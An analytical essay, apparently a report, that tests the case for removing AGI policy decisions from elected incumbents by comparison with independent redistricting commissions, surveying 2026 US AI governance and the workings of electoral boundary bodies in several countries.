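# Incumbent self-interest as a reason to take AGI decisions out of electoral politics

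## What is the argument, and which AGI decisions does it concern?

Depoliticization is the transfer of a public decision from elected officials to an independent body or a fixed procedure. Democracies do this routinely. Central banks set interest rates, judges try criminal cases, and in many countries and several American states a commission draws the electoral districts in which legislators later run. The commissions are unusual because legislators know their districts at least as well as any commissioner does, but lose the job because they have a stake in where the lines go. Lawyers have an old maxim for this, *nemo iudex in causa sua* (no one should be judge in his or her own cause), and the philosopher Philip Pettit has defended depoliticization on much the same ground.

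Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. AGI decisions are public decisions about how developers build and release such AI, how the state uses it, and who may have it. Many already arise with advanced AI, which includes today's strongest systems. Some of these decisions could help the officials who make them to stay in office. If legislators should not draw their own districts, perhaps they and the president should not control those decisions either.

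This proposal is difficult to justify because it goes beyond the technical questions that most people are willing to leave to technical bodies. Many AGI decisions are value-laden choices, which facts and expertise cannot settle because the answer depends on how one weighs competing goods. One such choice is how much risk of disaster to accept for faster medical research. Handing it to unelected people needs a stronger justification than their technical skill.

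### The argument in steps

The argument below carries the reasoning behind redistricting commissions over to AGI. It is a reconstruction, and no single author's published position.

1. Incumbents, meaning the people and parties now holding elected office, have a private stake in some AGI decisions. The stake may be re-election, party advantage or personal gain, as distinct from a view about the public good.
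2. That stake will distort their choices.
3. Elections do not reliably correct the distortion.
4. A body with less of a stake is available, or a legislature could create one.
5. So that body should take those decisions.

Premise 1 is easy to grant but proves little by itself. Incumbents have an electoral stake in nearly everything they do, including tax cuts and road repairs, and usually that is how democracy is supposed to work, because officials who want votes try to do what voters want. Premises 2 and 3 must therefore identify cases in which an official gains by escaping the voters' judgment. Drawing a safe seat is an example of entrenchment, the use of office to make one's own removal at later elections less likely. An AGI decision can also entrench an official if it lets them shape what voters hear or keep watch on opponents, but not if the official is merely chasing popularity, even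 foolishly.

Commissioners have careers, friends and political opinions, but premise 4 is only that they have less to gain from the particular decision than the incumbents do.

The argument assumes, in addition to its four premises, that the gain in impartiality is worth what voters lose when they can no longer remove the person who decides. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The argument also has to be assessed separately for each decision, because it might hold for a government chatbot and fail for a pause in AI development.

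### Insulation, and the other reasons for it

Insulation is the set of rules that keep elected officials from directing a decision-maker. Each of the usual rules limits one means of control. Appointment rules limit whom incumbents can put in, for instance by requiring a second chamber's consent or a balance between parties. Fixed terms, preferably staggered, stop a new government from replacing everyone at once. Officials who can be dismissed only for cause can lose their posts for misconduct or neglect, but not for an unwelcome decision. A budget of its own protects a body from legislators who would cut its funding rather than contest its decisions.

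The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has all of these features. The president nominates its governors and the Senate confirms them, they serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the law allows their removal only for cause, and the bank funds itself from its own income. Few American agencies have as much protection. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing the protection of agency heads against dismissal.

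Governments insulate bodies for at least four reasons, which are easy to run together:

- Expertise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors because legislators cannot judge a reactor design.
- Credible commitment to a long-term goal. An independent central bank can promise low inflation and be believed, where a government would face a standing temptation to stimulate the economy once people had come to trust the promise.
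- Continuity. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has a clean-up programme that will run past 2100, longer than any government can plan for (ministers still approve its strategy, so its insulation is partial).
- Self-interest. A redistricting commission draws the lines because the legislators would be drawing them for themselves.

One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine officials without the defect in question. If every minister were a nuclear engineer, the case from expertise would vanish. If ministers could bind themselves to a promise, the case from commitment would vanish too, and if they stayed in office for fifty years, little would remain of the case from continuity. But a legislator with all three advantages would still be the wrong person to draw his own district, because he would still have a personal interest in the result. In practice the reasons overlap. A cut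 in interest rates just before an election looks like self-interest, but the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the commitment problem arises even for a government that wants only the public good.

The distinction matters for AGI because the self-interest reason covers more kinds of decisions than expertise does. Expertise justifies delegating only the factual part of a question, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The self-interest reason can also apply to value judgments. Reformers take districting away from legislators, for example, even though it requires choosing among compact districts, competitive districts and districts that keep communities together. But the self-interest reason offers less assurance than expertise, because it gives reason to think only that the independent body lacks one motive to decide badly, not that it will decide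 well.

### Seven decisions and who takes them now

Seven AGI decisions are concrete enough to test the argument on:

1. Public communication: what answers a government AI system gives to citizens, and which subjects it avoids.
2. Domestic surveillance: which AI tools the police and intelligence agencies may use on people at home.
3. Political content rules: what slant disqualifies a model from government purchase.
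4. Release: whether a developer may release a model with dangerous capabilities.
5. Access: who may use the strongest systems, and how early.
6. Computing power: who gets advanced chips and time on public supercomputers.
7. A pause: whether development should stop for a time, and who decides when it resumes.

In the United States, presidential appointees or the AI companies themselves now take nearly all of these decisions.

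The most vivid recent example comes from public communication. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration opened America.gov, a chatbot meant as a single entrance to federal services. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that President Trump's order put the General Services Administration, the National Design Studio and the Office of Management and Budget in charge of the platform. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. When Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 election, it answered that official sources show no fraud large enough to change the result, which contradicts Trump. Boston 25 News' *Trump touts America.gov* recounts that the chatbot began to decline the same question as political while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached.

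The evidence does not establish that this sequence was interference, though it looks like it. The news agency AFP, in a report published in Romanian as *Robotul guvernamental american nu mai răspunde la întrebări despre alegerile din 2020*, judged it hard to determine whether the government had changed the chatbot's settings, and noted that the chatbot continued to contradict Trump about inflation. The White House promised further updates but did not clarify whether the settings had been changed. A nervous engineer could have added the filter without being told to. The episode does show that offices under the president control a channel through which citizens learn about the president, and that the public has no easy way to check how they use that control.

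The executive branch also conducts domestic surveillance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Homeland Security choose their own tools, within limits set by statutes and courts. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance in the next Congress.

On political content, Trump signed an order in July 2025 that stops the federal government from using models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". Deciding what counts as a bias is clearly a value-laden choice, and it falls to officials who work for a president the models often discuss.

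Release and access fall under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licence or clearance before release, so the company decides whether to release a model. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the officials completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, so voters could not judge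 how the officials had drawn it up.

Officials control computing power more directly than any other area. The Energy Secretary runs the Genesis Mission, a programme that joins federal supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers as of May, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. The allegation is unproven, and a department spokesman said that the department followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that drew most of the criticism. The alleged motive is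 personal gain rather than re-election, but premise 1 covers both.

No public official or body is designated to decide on a pause. Executive Order 14409 creates no power to order one, and it is debatable whether a president could do so under an emergency statute. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants Congress to authorize the government to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For now, each company decides for itself. Acting together is legally risky because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over an alleged agreement among developers to "pace" their work, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

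Prosecution bears on every decision in the list. In October 2026 the Attorney General set up a task force on AI cases, which he or his designees chair. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, on opening an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Political appointees can therefore hear early about a case against an AI company, whether the company is a friend or an enemy of the administration, though notice alone does not let them veto the case.

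### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two initiatives in autumn 2026 might seem to have changed this. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring describe its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The companies envisage turning these steps into law only "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not accept a common auditor chosen by the government or a single testing method.

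On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include Wiles, the defense secretary and Vice President JD Vance, who is an elected incumbent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials expect the Force to leave managing risks mainly to industry, according to the same report.

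The Force has none of the devices of insulation. The president chose its leaders and they answer to him. Ferguson's place is the most telling, because the Federal Trade Commission was for decades the textbook example of an agency outside the president's direction. The Force also makes none of the seven listed decisions. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter, under which the Force reviews risks and the reporting of AI incidents, and recommends how the government could respond under powers it already has. It has 120 days to report on those risks and on what role the government should play. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force had adopted its charter by mid-October,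 and counting from then would put the deadline in mid-February.

The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Letting a company hire its own auditor only weakly satisfies *nemo iudex*, and it addresses the company's self-interest, not the incumbents'.

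The midterm elections of November 2026 bear on premise 3. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the claim that elections cannot discipline officials over AI. The poll question combined AI with data centers, which are largely a local grievance about electricity and land, and the vote left in place the president whose appointees make most of the decisions above. Congress will at least have new leaders with subpoena power and a draft statute, the FRONTIER Act, which in its latest reported version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. But the new majority has its own stakes in these decisions. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select House panel on AI in order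 to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

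## Why should officials not decide matters that affect their own re-election?

A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court, and nobody first has to show that she would have ruled dishonestly. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, extends the same rule, *nemo iudex*, to elected office. He does not claim that politicians are worse than other people. Even officials who sincerely want the common good, he argues, will respond to their own or their party's interest in re-election, so nobody can rely on them to decide a question on its merits when the answer affects that interest. (The rule has its opponents, among them the constitutional lawyer Adrian Vermeule, who thinks that constitutions often have good reason to break it.)

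### Pettit's examples

Pettit's clear case is deciding where electoral boundaries run and how many seats each area receives. Many countries have given both decisions to electoral commissions. A commission has to justify its choices under strict guidelines that all sides of politics have had to accept, and it can expect a public outcry if the justification is poor. Pettit thinks these pressures make it very likely that commissions will decide based only on the common good. He adds that politicians also benefit, because they avoid many fruitless battles over boundaries.

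Pettit would let parliament keep what he calls "hands-off" control. He does not give details, but he seems to mean that parliament creates the commission and could change its rules or abolish it, but leaves individual decisions alone. A government that wanted a safer seat could still interfere, but it would have to overrule the commission or rewrite its guidelines in front of its opponents, instead of drawing the electoral boundaries itself. Pettit does not explain what would stop a majority that was willing to do this openly.

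Many people suspect governments of spending money in marginal seats, which either side could win, when the need is greater elsewhere. Pettit suggests a new commission to review large government expenditures that benefit seats marginal to some stipulated degree, and approve or reject them. He admits that he cannot say how such a commission would be made up and asks only that people investigate the idea. It would have a harder job than a boundary commission, because a new hospital in a marginal town may be a bribe, or the town may need one. In a country with many marginal seats, the commission would also have to review the government's decisions on much of the budget.

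Pettit's remaining examples concern a different problem. Any lenient sentencing system, however well it works, will eventually spare someone who goes on to commit a horrific crime, and an ambitious politician can then win votes by demanding harsher punishment for everyone. Pettit cites the 1988 American presidential campaign, in which George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over Willie Horton, who had committed a notorious crime while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. He wants a commission to set sentencing guidelines and a similar body for prostitution, where he thinks voters' moral ideals can block a regulated system that would protect prostitutes better than a ban. He recommends deliberative polls for the siting of roads, prisons and airports, where a few people with much to lose can out-organize the many who would gain a little. In these polls, a random sample of perhaps 300 people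 study and discuss a question before giving their opinions.

These last proposals may be sensible, but *nemo iudex* does not support them. The politician who promises longer sentences is offering voters what they ask for, and they can still vote him out if the policy goes badly. Anyone who wants to take sentencing away from him has to believe that the voters are wrong, or that anger has led them to want something they would reject on reflection. The case for boundary commissions requires no such belief. A reader can therefore accept Pettit's first example and reject most of the rest, even though he presents them all as effects of the same electoral interest.

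### What elections do well and badly

Pettit concedes that moving decisions to unelected bodies is undemocratic if democracy means that the people impose their collective will. He prefers to see democracy as a system for making "public valuations" govern what the state does. These are the considerations that people come to recognize as relevant for everyone when they argue about public policy. They include general prosperity and the complaint that a plan would make life hard for people in rural areas, but not "this would help my side". Pettit defends this conception only briefly, saying that it avoids the puzzle of how millions of people could have a single will and that it fits an old republican ideal of government for the common good.

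A government fails by this standard if it overlooks a policy that public valuations support, which Pettit calls a false negative. It also fails if it adopts a policy that serves only a faction and presents it as being in everyone's interest, which he calls a false positive.

Suppose a town has no bus to its hospital. A candidate who notices can win votes by promising one, and the fear of losing the next election gives her a reason to deliver it. Elections are good at finding unmet needs like this, although Pettit adds that campaign money and lobbying routinely distort the process. Now suppose the winning party runs the bus past its own supporters' houses and calls the route efficient. The supporters will not object, and other voters may never learn how the party chose the route. Another election will not help much if the supporters are a majority or if the insiders can hide what they did.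 Residents left off the route need a court, an ombudsman or a similar body where they can demand reasons and have some prospect of getting the route changed.

Pettit calls this second kind of control contestation. He compares elected representatives to authors and citizens to editors. An editor sometimes rejects or amends an article, but more often she influences it because the writer anticipates her reaction. She shares responsibility even for the articles she leaves alone, because she could have intervened. Sensible editors also publish guidelines so they don't have to fight over every article. Electoral commissions are like these guidelines because they prevent abuses that people would otherwise have to challenge one at a time. Pettit puts official auditors, statisticians and census bureaus in the same class. None of them can do the job if the politicians whose conduct is in question control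 them, so he regards some depoliticization as part of democracy.

Pettit's defence works only if people share enough considerations for someone to apply them. He accepts that in most cases people will weigh the considerations differently, but says their common ground may still support a procedure for settling the matter, such as a vote, a lottery or referral to "a presumptively impartial committee or umpire". His defence then relies heavily on the umpire, and his critics doubt that an unelected umpire can have the authority to weigh values for everybody else.

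### Ely's judges and the party cartel

In the United States, legislators usually draw the electoral districts, a practice that *The Constitutionalization of Democratic Politics* (Pildes, 2004) calls "uniquely American". Judges were the obvious people to restrain them, so the American debate over the same problem began with the question of when an unelected judge may overrule a legislature.

John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) contains the best-known answer. Ely thought judges should mostly leave contested values to the voters and intervene when the democratic process itself breaks down. This happens when a majority mistreats a minority out of prejudice, or when officeholders block what Ely calls the channels of political change to keep their opponents out of power. *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, by the law professors Doerfler and Moyn (2022), quotes his line that elected representatives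 are "the last persons we should trust" to identify such a failure. Judges with life tenure and protected salaries have less to gain from deciding whether one has occurred.

Ely had in mind Tennessee, where the legislature had not redrawn its districts since 1901 even though people had been moving to the cities. Rural legislators held their seats because of the old lines, so to redraw them, they would have had to vote themselves out of office. City voters could not fix this at the next election either, because the old lines diluted their votes. In 1962 the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to the map in *Baker v. Carr*, and two years later it required state legislative districts to have roughly equal populations. Ely applied the same reasoning to limits on political speech, which officials have an obvious motive to impose on their critics.

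Ely's argument does not require judges to be wise or free of opinions, only to have less at stake than legislators do. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, finds that Ely's principles were never put to use in most areas of constitutional law, and that his argument about political channels has had the most effect in election law.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes shifted attention from individual officeholders to parties. Their *Politics as Markets* (1998) compares the dominant parties to firms that have cornered a market and now use its rules to lock out competitors. Pildes later described the approach as structural, because it treats competition across the political system as a value the law should protect. A court that asks only whether a rule violates some individual's rights can miss the harm to competition. Issacharoff and Pildes criticized the Supreme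 Court for upholding Hawaii's ban on write-in votes and Minnesota's ban on candidates who run for two parties at once. Neither rule burdens any one voter very much, but rules like these can help established parties keep newcomers out.

Agreement between the parties does not remove the conflict of interest, because they can collude against voters the way two firms can collude to fix prices. If Republicans and Democrats in a legislature agree to give every sitting member a safe seat, no legislator has a reason to complain, but voters lose most of their power to vote any of them out.

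### Legislators as company directors

Rave (2013), in *Politicians as Fiduciaries*, compares legislators who draw their own districts to a director who sells her own land to her company. American courts seldom second-guess business decisions, because directors know more about business than judges do. But this director has a duty of loyalty to the company and a personal interest in a high price. A court will therefore examine the sale strictly, and typically cancel it, unless a neutral process has approved it, such as a vote of shareholders or of directors with no stake in the sale. Rave argues that legislators likewise breach a duty of loyalty when they manipulate election law to their own advantage, and that an independent commission can supply the neutral approval. He wants courts to review district maps more strictly where no such process exists.

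The comparison answers the defence that legislators know their districts best. The director may well know the land market best, but the law disregards her expertise for one transaction and leaves her in charge of all the others. The rule applies without proof that she cheated. Criddle (2017), in *Liberty in Loyalty*, describes it as a categorical prohibition on unauthorized conflicts of interest.

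In their published response to Rave, *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law*, Leib, Ponet and Serota (2013) challenge the word "unauthorized". They point out that the federal and state constitutions themselves tell legislators to draw districts, and compare this to a company charter that allows the directors to vote on their own pay. They also ask whom a legislator is supposed to be loyal to. A member of the New York State Assembly owes something to her district, but she also makes law for the whole state, and she might sincerely believe that the map that suits her is best for New York. Finally, 149 of the Assembly's 150 members don't represent District 77 and have no direct stake in its boundary, so on Rave's own analogy their votes could supply the disinterested approval.

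The first of these points is a good reason for a court to hesitate, but it does not help decide what a constitution should authorize. The point about the 149 other members is weaker than it looks, because legislators ordinarily vote on a map of the whole state, so each member's vote for her neighbour's boundary is also a vote for her own. Similarly, a board would not be considered disinterested if every director were selling land to the company and they all approved the sales together.

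The hardest case for Rave is the legislator who honestly believes her own victory is good for the state, as most politicians probably do. A court could not find her disloyal in any ordinary sense, and a theory that required bad faith would not cover her. *Nemo iudex*, the principle that no one should judge their own case, avoids this difficulty because it concerns her position, not her motives. Leib, Ponet and Serota are also right that parties drive much of what Rave blames on individuals, which is a reason to prefer Issacharoff and Pildes's account of the problem. Leib, Ponet and Serota accept that independent redistricting bodies might be good, and object mainly to Rave's reliance on judges.

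### Why the district map is such a strong case

Officials have a stake in almost everything they do, so a stake alone doesn't distinguish drawing a district map from cutting taxes. One difference is that the map benefits them more directly. A tax cut helps an official win re-election only if voters like it, while a boundary drawn in her favor helps her even if they hate it, because it changes which voters she faces.

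The other difference is that the decision weakens the election in which voters would punish her for it. Take an invented state with 100 voters in ten districts of ten. The ruling party has 45 supporters and the opposition has 55, so the ruling party would lose office if seats matched votes. But its legislators pack 27 opposition voters into three districts, which the party loses by nine to one, and draw the other seven so that it leads by six to four. The party then wins seven of the ten seats with 45 percent of the vote.

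Suppose the voters are now furious, and the ruling party loses five percentage points in every district. It still holds all seven seats. If its support falls evenly across the state, the party keeps them all until its share of the vote drops to about 35 percent, when the seven districts become ties. The map protects the party that drew it from anger about corruption, a failed war, or the map itself, and it usually stays in force until the next census.

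Officials who decide matters that affect their own re-election can entrench themselves. This undermines the usual justification for leaving hard choices to elected officials, which is that voters can remove those who choose badly. That justification is a reasonable answer to complaints about self-interest in most of politics, but it fails for an official who draws her own district, because she has made herself harder to remove.

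Pettit's other examples look different by this test. A government that builds a hospital in a marginal seat has a direct stake in the decision, but the voters elsewhere who paid for it keep their full power to vote the government out. Where the law bars prisoners from voting, harsher sentencing takes the vote away from some people, but all other voters remain as free as before to remove the politicians who introduced it. A cut in interest rates before an election may help the government once, but inflation follows and the next election works normally. There may be good reasons to insulate some of these decisions, but the danger of entrenchment is not a strong one. Some cases are harder to classify. Strict limits on campaign spending can protect sitting members, because challengers need money to become known, yet many people support such limits for reasons unrelated to anyone's re-election.

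### Can anyone be neutral about democracy?

Doerfler and Moyn do not dispute that politicians have an interest in the rules of elections, but they deny that judges are disinterested. A judge with life tenure cannot lose her job in an election, but she may care very much which party wins, an interest Ely left out. Doerfler and Moyn draw on a similar argument by Daryl Levinson and Pildes about James Madison, who expected Congress to guard its powers against the president. In practice, members of the president's party tend to leave him alone because they want his policies to succeed. Party politicians appoint judges, who can be expected to side with their ideological allies in much the same way.

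The Supreme Court's record supports them. Partisan gerrymandering is the abuse that best fits Ely's theory, yet the judges he relied on refused to deal with it. In 1986 the Court held that judges could hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, but it let the challenged map stand. In 2004 four conservative justices said there was no workable standard, while the four liberals proposed three different ones. In 2019 a conservative majority barred federal courts from hearing such claims. When Doerfler and Moyn wrote, the Court had never struck down a map for partisan gerrymandering.

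They also argue that judges could not have been neutral even if they had tried, because people disagree about what a fair map is. Someone who thinks a party's share of seats should match its share of votes has reason to oppose single-member districts however they are drawn, and perhaps to favor proportional representation. Justice Stephen Breyer saw merit in winner-take-all districts, which represent places, make clear which party is responsible for what the government does, and produce more stable governments. Others want a map that gives racial minorities a fair chance to elect someone. Choosing among these goals means taking a political position. Supposedly neutral criteria do not avoid the choice, because a great many maps satisfy them and anyone with modern software can tell which party each map would help. There is also little agreement about which maps are so extreme that everyone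 must condemn them.

The objection applies to commissions as well as courts. Doerfler and Moyn say they are not questioning the wisdom of independent redistricting commissions, but they insist that somebody must tell the commissioners what criteria to apply, and that the choice of criteria is also contestable.

Doerfler and Moyn show that whoever sets the rules has to make a value judgment, but not that the person with a seat to lose should make it. When two heirs disagree about how to divide an estate fairly, and reasonable people could side with either, nobody concludes that one heir should decide. If anything, the disagreement makes the conflict of interest worse. Outsiders can catch a person who cheats on a question with one right answer, but when a question has dozens of defensible answers, an interested person can pick the one that suits her and give a respectable reason for it. Legislators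 do this when they choose, from the many maps that satisfy the official criteria, the one that keeps them in office.

Ideology is a problem for every possible decision-maker, but legislators also have their jobs at stake. Having someone else draw the district maps removes that second motive, though not the first. A commission with equal numbers from each major party can at least set one ideology against the other, which a court with a majority appointed by one party's presidents cannot do, but it doesn't check the interest that the two parties share. Richard Bellamy, whom Doerfler and Moyn credit with the best general argument against judicial power, allowed that "perhaps" judges have fewer incentives than politicians to distort the process. Doerfler and Moyn think he conceded too much, but the case against letting legislators draw their own districts requires only that someone else have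 less incentive to distort the process.

Doerfler and Moyn would leave the rules of democracy to elected politicians, because politicians who fear losing votes will give way to popular pressure. Their example is the Democratic Party's superdelegates, officeholders and party leaders who could back any presidential candidate they liked at the party's convention. A supporter of Bernie Sanders sued over the system in 2016, and a federal judge quickly dismissed the case. Sanders's allies then won a change by bargaining, since the party needed his voters. Under the new rules, superdelegates help choose the nominee only if no candidate wins a majority of the other delegates. Doerfler and Moyn call this example merely suggestive. It is weaker evidence about gerrymandering, because the bargain depended on the party's fear of losing an election. In the ten-district example, nearly a tenth of the electorate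 could desert the ruling party without costing it a seat, so the party would have little reason to bargain.

The critique shows that Ely's confidence that judges would keep the channels of political change open is unjustified, and the problem of criteria remains. Pettit's condition that all sides accept the guidelines in advance helps somewhat, since a general rule leaves less room for favours than a free choice of map. But partisans can also predict the effects of general rules. A party whose voters are concentrated in cities may lose seats if districts have to be compact, and its leaders will know this when they negotiate.

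Such agreement may also be getting harder to reach. Charles, Fuentes-Rohwer and Peale (2026), in *Reconstructing (The Law of) Democracy*, argue that American election law used to work because both parties accepted roughly the same idea of democracy, so courts could apply it without choosing a side. Each party now describes the other as a threat to democracy, so an arbiter who rules for one will look complicit to the other. Charles and colleagues conclude that courts can buy time but that structural reform has to come through politics. In a state without ballot initiatives, that means going through the legislators who draw the maps.

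## How do independent electoral and redistricting bodies work, and how well?

In 2001 California's Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office and could have drawn maps that hurt the Republicans, but they gave both parties safe seats. A harsher plan would have risked a referendum, and the Democrats were content with the seats they already had. Issacharoff and Pildes had warned about this kind of bargain between parties, and it helped discredit map-drawing by legislators. In 2008 voters approved an initiative that gave a Citizens Redistricting Commission the job of drawing the state legislature's districts. A second initiative in 2010 added the state's congressional districts.

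### How California's commission works

The State Auditor runs the selection, and most of the rules are meant to keep out politicians and their associates. Applicants must have voted in two of the last three elections and kept the same party registration, or none, for five years. The rules exclude anyone who in the previous ten years has run for office, worked for a candidate or party, been a registered lobbyist or given a candidate $2,000 or more. They also exclude anyone whose immediate relative has done any of these things in that period.

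Cain (2012), in *Redistricting Commissions*, describes the first round. More than 36,000 people expressed interest, and 4,547 of them completed an application with four essays and three letters of recommendation. A panel from the Auditor's office cut these to 120: forty Democrats, forty Republicans and forty people registered with neither party. Regulations reproduced by the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2022) tell the panel to look for analytical skill, an ability to be impartial and an appreciation of the state's diversity. After interviews, sixty applicants remained. Only then did legislators take part. The four party leaders could each strike two names from each group of twenty, which left 36 people, and the Auditor drew eight of them by lot. Those eight chose the last six, with instructions to reflect the state's diversity. (They did better on race and sex than on class,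 since every commissioner had a college degree.)

Party leaders can therefore remove applicants they fear but cannot choose the commissioners, and the lottery makes it hard to get an ally onto the commission. Commissioners may not hold elective office for ten years after they serve, and may not work for the legislature or as lobbyists for five years, so a party has few ways to reward them for helping it.

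The full commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party. A map needs at least three votes from each group, so three Democrats, three Republicans or two of the other members can block it. This gives Republicans more weight than their share of registered voters would, which was about 31 percent in 2011, compared with 44 percent for Democrats. If the commissioners deadlock or voters reject their map in a referendum, the state supreme court appoints experts to draw the lines, so a group that blocks every map can't be sure of getting a better one.

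The state constitution also lists the commission's criteria in strict order of priority:

1. Equal population.
2. Compliance with the federal Voting Rights Act, which protects the voting power of racial minorities.
3. Contiguity, so that no district has detached pieces.
4. Keeping together cities, counties, neighborhoods and "communities of interest", which are adjoining populations with common social and economic interests.
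5. Compactness.
6. Nesting, which means fitting two Assembly districts inside each state Senate district.

Commissioners cannot split a city to make a district more compact, because keeping cities whole ranks above compactness. The ranking is a choice among values, but voters made it when they approved the initiatives. Commissioners also may not favor a party or candidate, or consider where an incumbent lives. The criteria do not include competitiveness, which reformers expected to follow once the people drawing the lines had no seats to protect.

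The commission held 34 public meetings and received more than 20,000 written comments, and partisans took advantage of this process. Cain cites a ProPublica investigation which found that Democrats seemed to have organized local witnesses to ask for district lines that suited their incumbents. Some witnesses came from front groups or were undisclosed paid lobbyists.

### Arizona's removed chair

Arizona's commission, which voters created in 2000, has only five members. A state body that normally screens candidates for the appeals courts picks 25 finalists, and the four party leaders in the legislature each choose one of them. Those four members then choose a chair who belongs to neither party and who casts the deciding vote when the parties disagree.

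In 2011 that chair was Colleen Mathis. The commission hired a mapping firm with Democratic ties, and Republicans accused her of lobbying for the firm in breach of the open-meetings law and of destroying documents. The commission then published a draft congressional map that seemed to make some Republican seats more competitive. Governor Jan Brewer removed Mathis with the consent of the state Senate, which voted on party lines. Arizona's constitution allows removal for "gross misconduct", and Cain observes that this can apparently include proposing boundaries the majority party dislikes. The state supreme court reinstated Mathis within weeks. The legislature then sued for control of the congressional map, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the commission.

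The for-cause rule protected Mathis, but only because a court was willing to enforce it against a governor. California's commission faced no such attack in 2011, which Cain attributes to the majority party being reasonably content with its maps. Both commissions also depend on their legislatures for money, and they need it for years because losing parties sue. Arizona's first commission spent about $9.5 million, most of it after 2002, when its main work was done.

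### Britain and Canada

Parliamentary democracies with single-member districts have handled the same problem with much simpler procedures. Canada's Parliament drew its own districts until 1964. Since then, a three-member commission in each province has redrawn them after every ten-year census. The province's chief justice appoints a judge to chair the commission, and the Speaker of the House of Commons appoints the other two members, who are often academics or retired officials. The law reserves no commission seats for parties and does not use a lottery to choose members. Members of Parliament may object to a proposed map, and the commission must consider their objections, but it makes the final decision.

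Britain has four boundary commissions, one each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and in practice a senior judge leads each of them. For decades Parliament had to approve their proposals, and governments exploited this. In 1969 the Home Secretary, James Callaghan, presented new boundaries that were likely to cost Labour seats, as the law required him to, and then asked Labour members to vote them down. They did, and Labour fought and lost the 1970 election on the old boundaries. In 2013 the Liberal Democrats joined Labour to postpone another review. Under a 2020 law, the commissions' recommendations now take effect without a vote in Parliament.

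Parliament still sets the rules that the British commissions apply, including the number of seats and how much districts may differ in size, and parties fight over those rules instead. But few people in Britain accuse the commissioners of working for a party. Cain thinks this arrangement would be harder to copy in the United States, where nonpartisan expertise is weaker and the courts and civil service are more partisan. American reformers turned to ordinary citizens because they couldn't find enough officials both parties trusted.

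### Do commissions draw fairer maps?

Counting each party's seats won't settle how well redistricting commissions work, because Democrats tend to be concentrated in cities, and even a computer that ignores politics may draw maps that waste many of their votes. States that adopt commissions also differ from those that don't, so differences in their election results may not be due to the commissions.

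McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*. They collected the rules for drawing congressional maps after the 2010 and 2020 censuses in every state with more than one district. They modeled each state's process as a game in which both parties try to tilt the map as far as the rules allow, and used the solution to score how much leeway politicians have. Michigan's score for maximum leeway fell from near the top of the scale to zero after voters moved map-drawing from the legislature to a commission that no party can veto. The researchers then used an algorithm that ignores party data to draw a sample of maps for each state, and measured how far the real map departed from that sample. They compared how this measure changed between the two rounds in states that had reformed and in similar states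 that had not.

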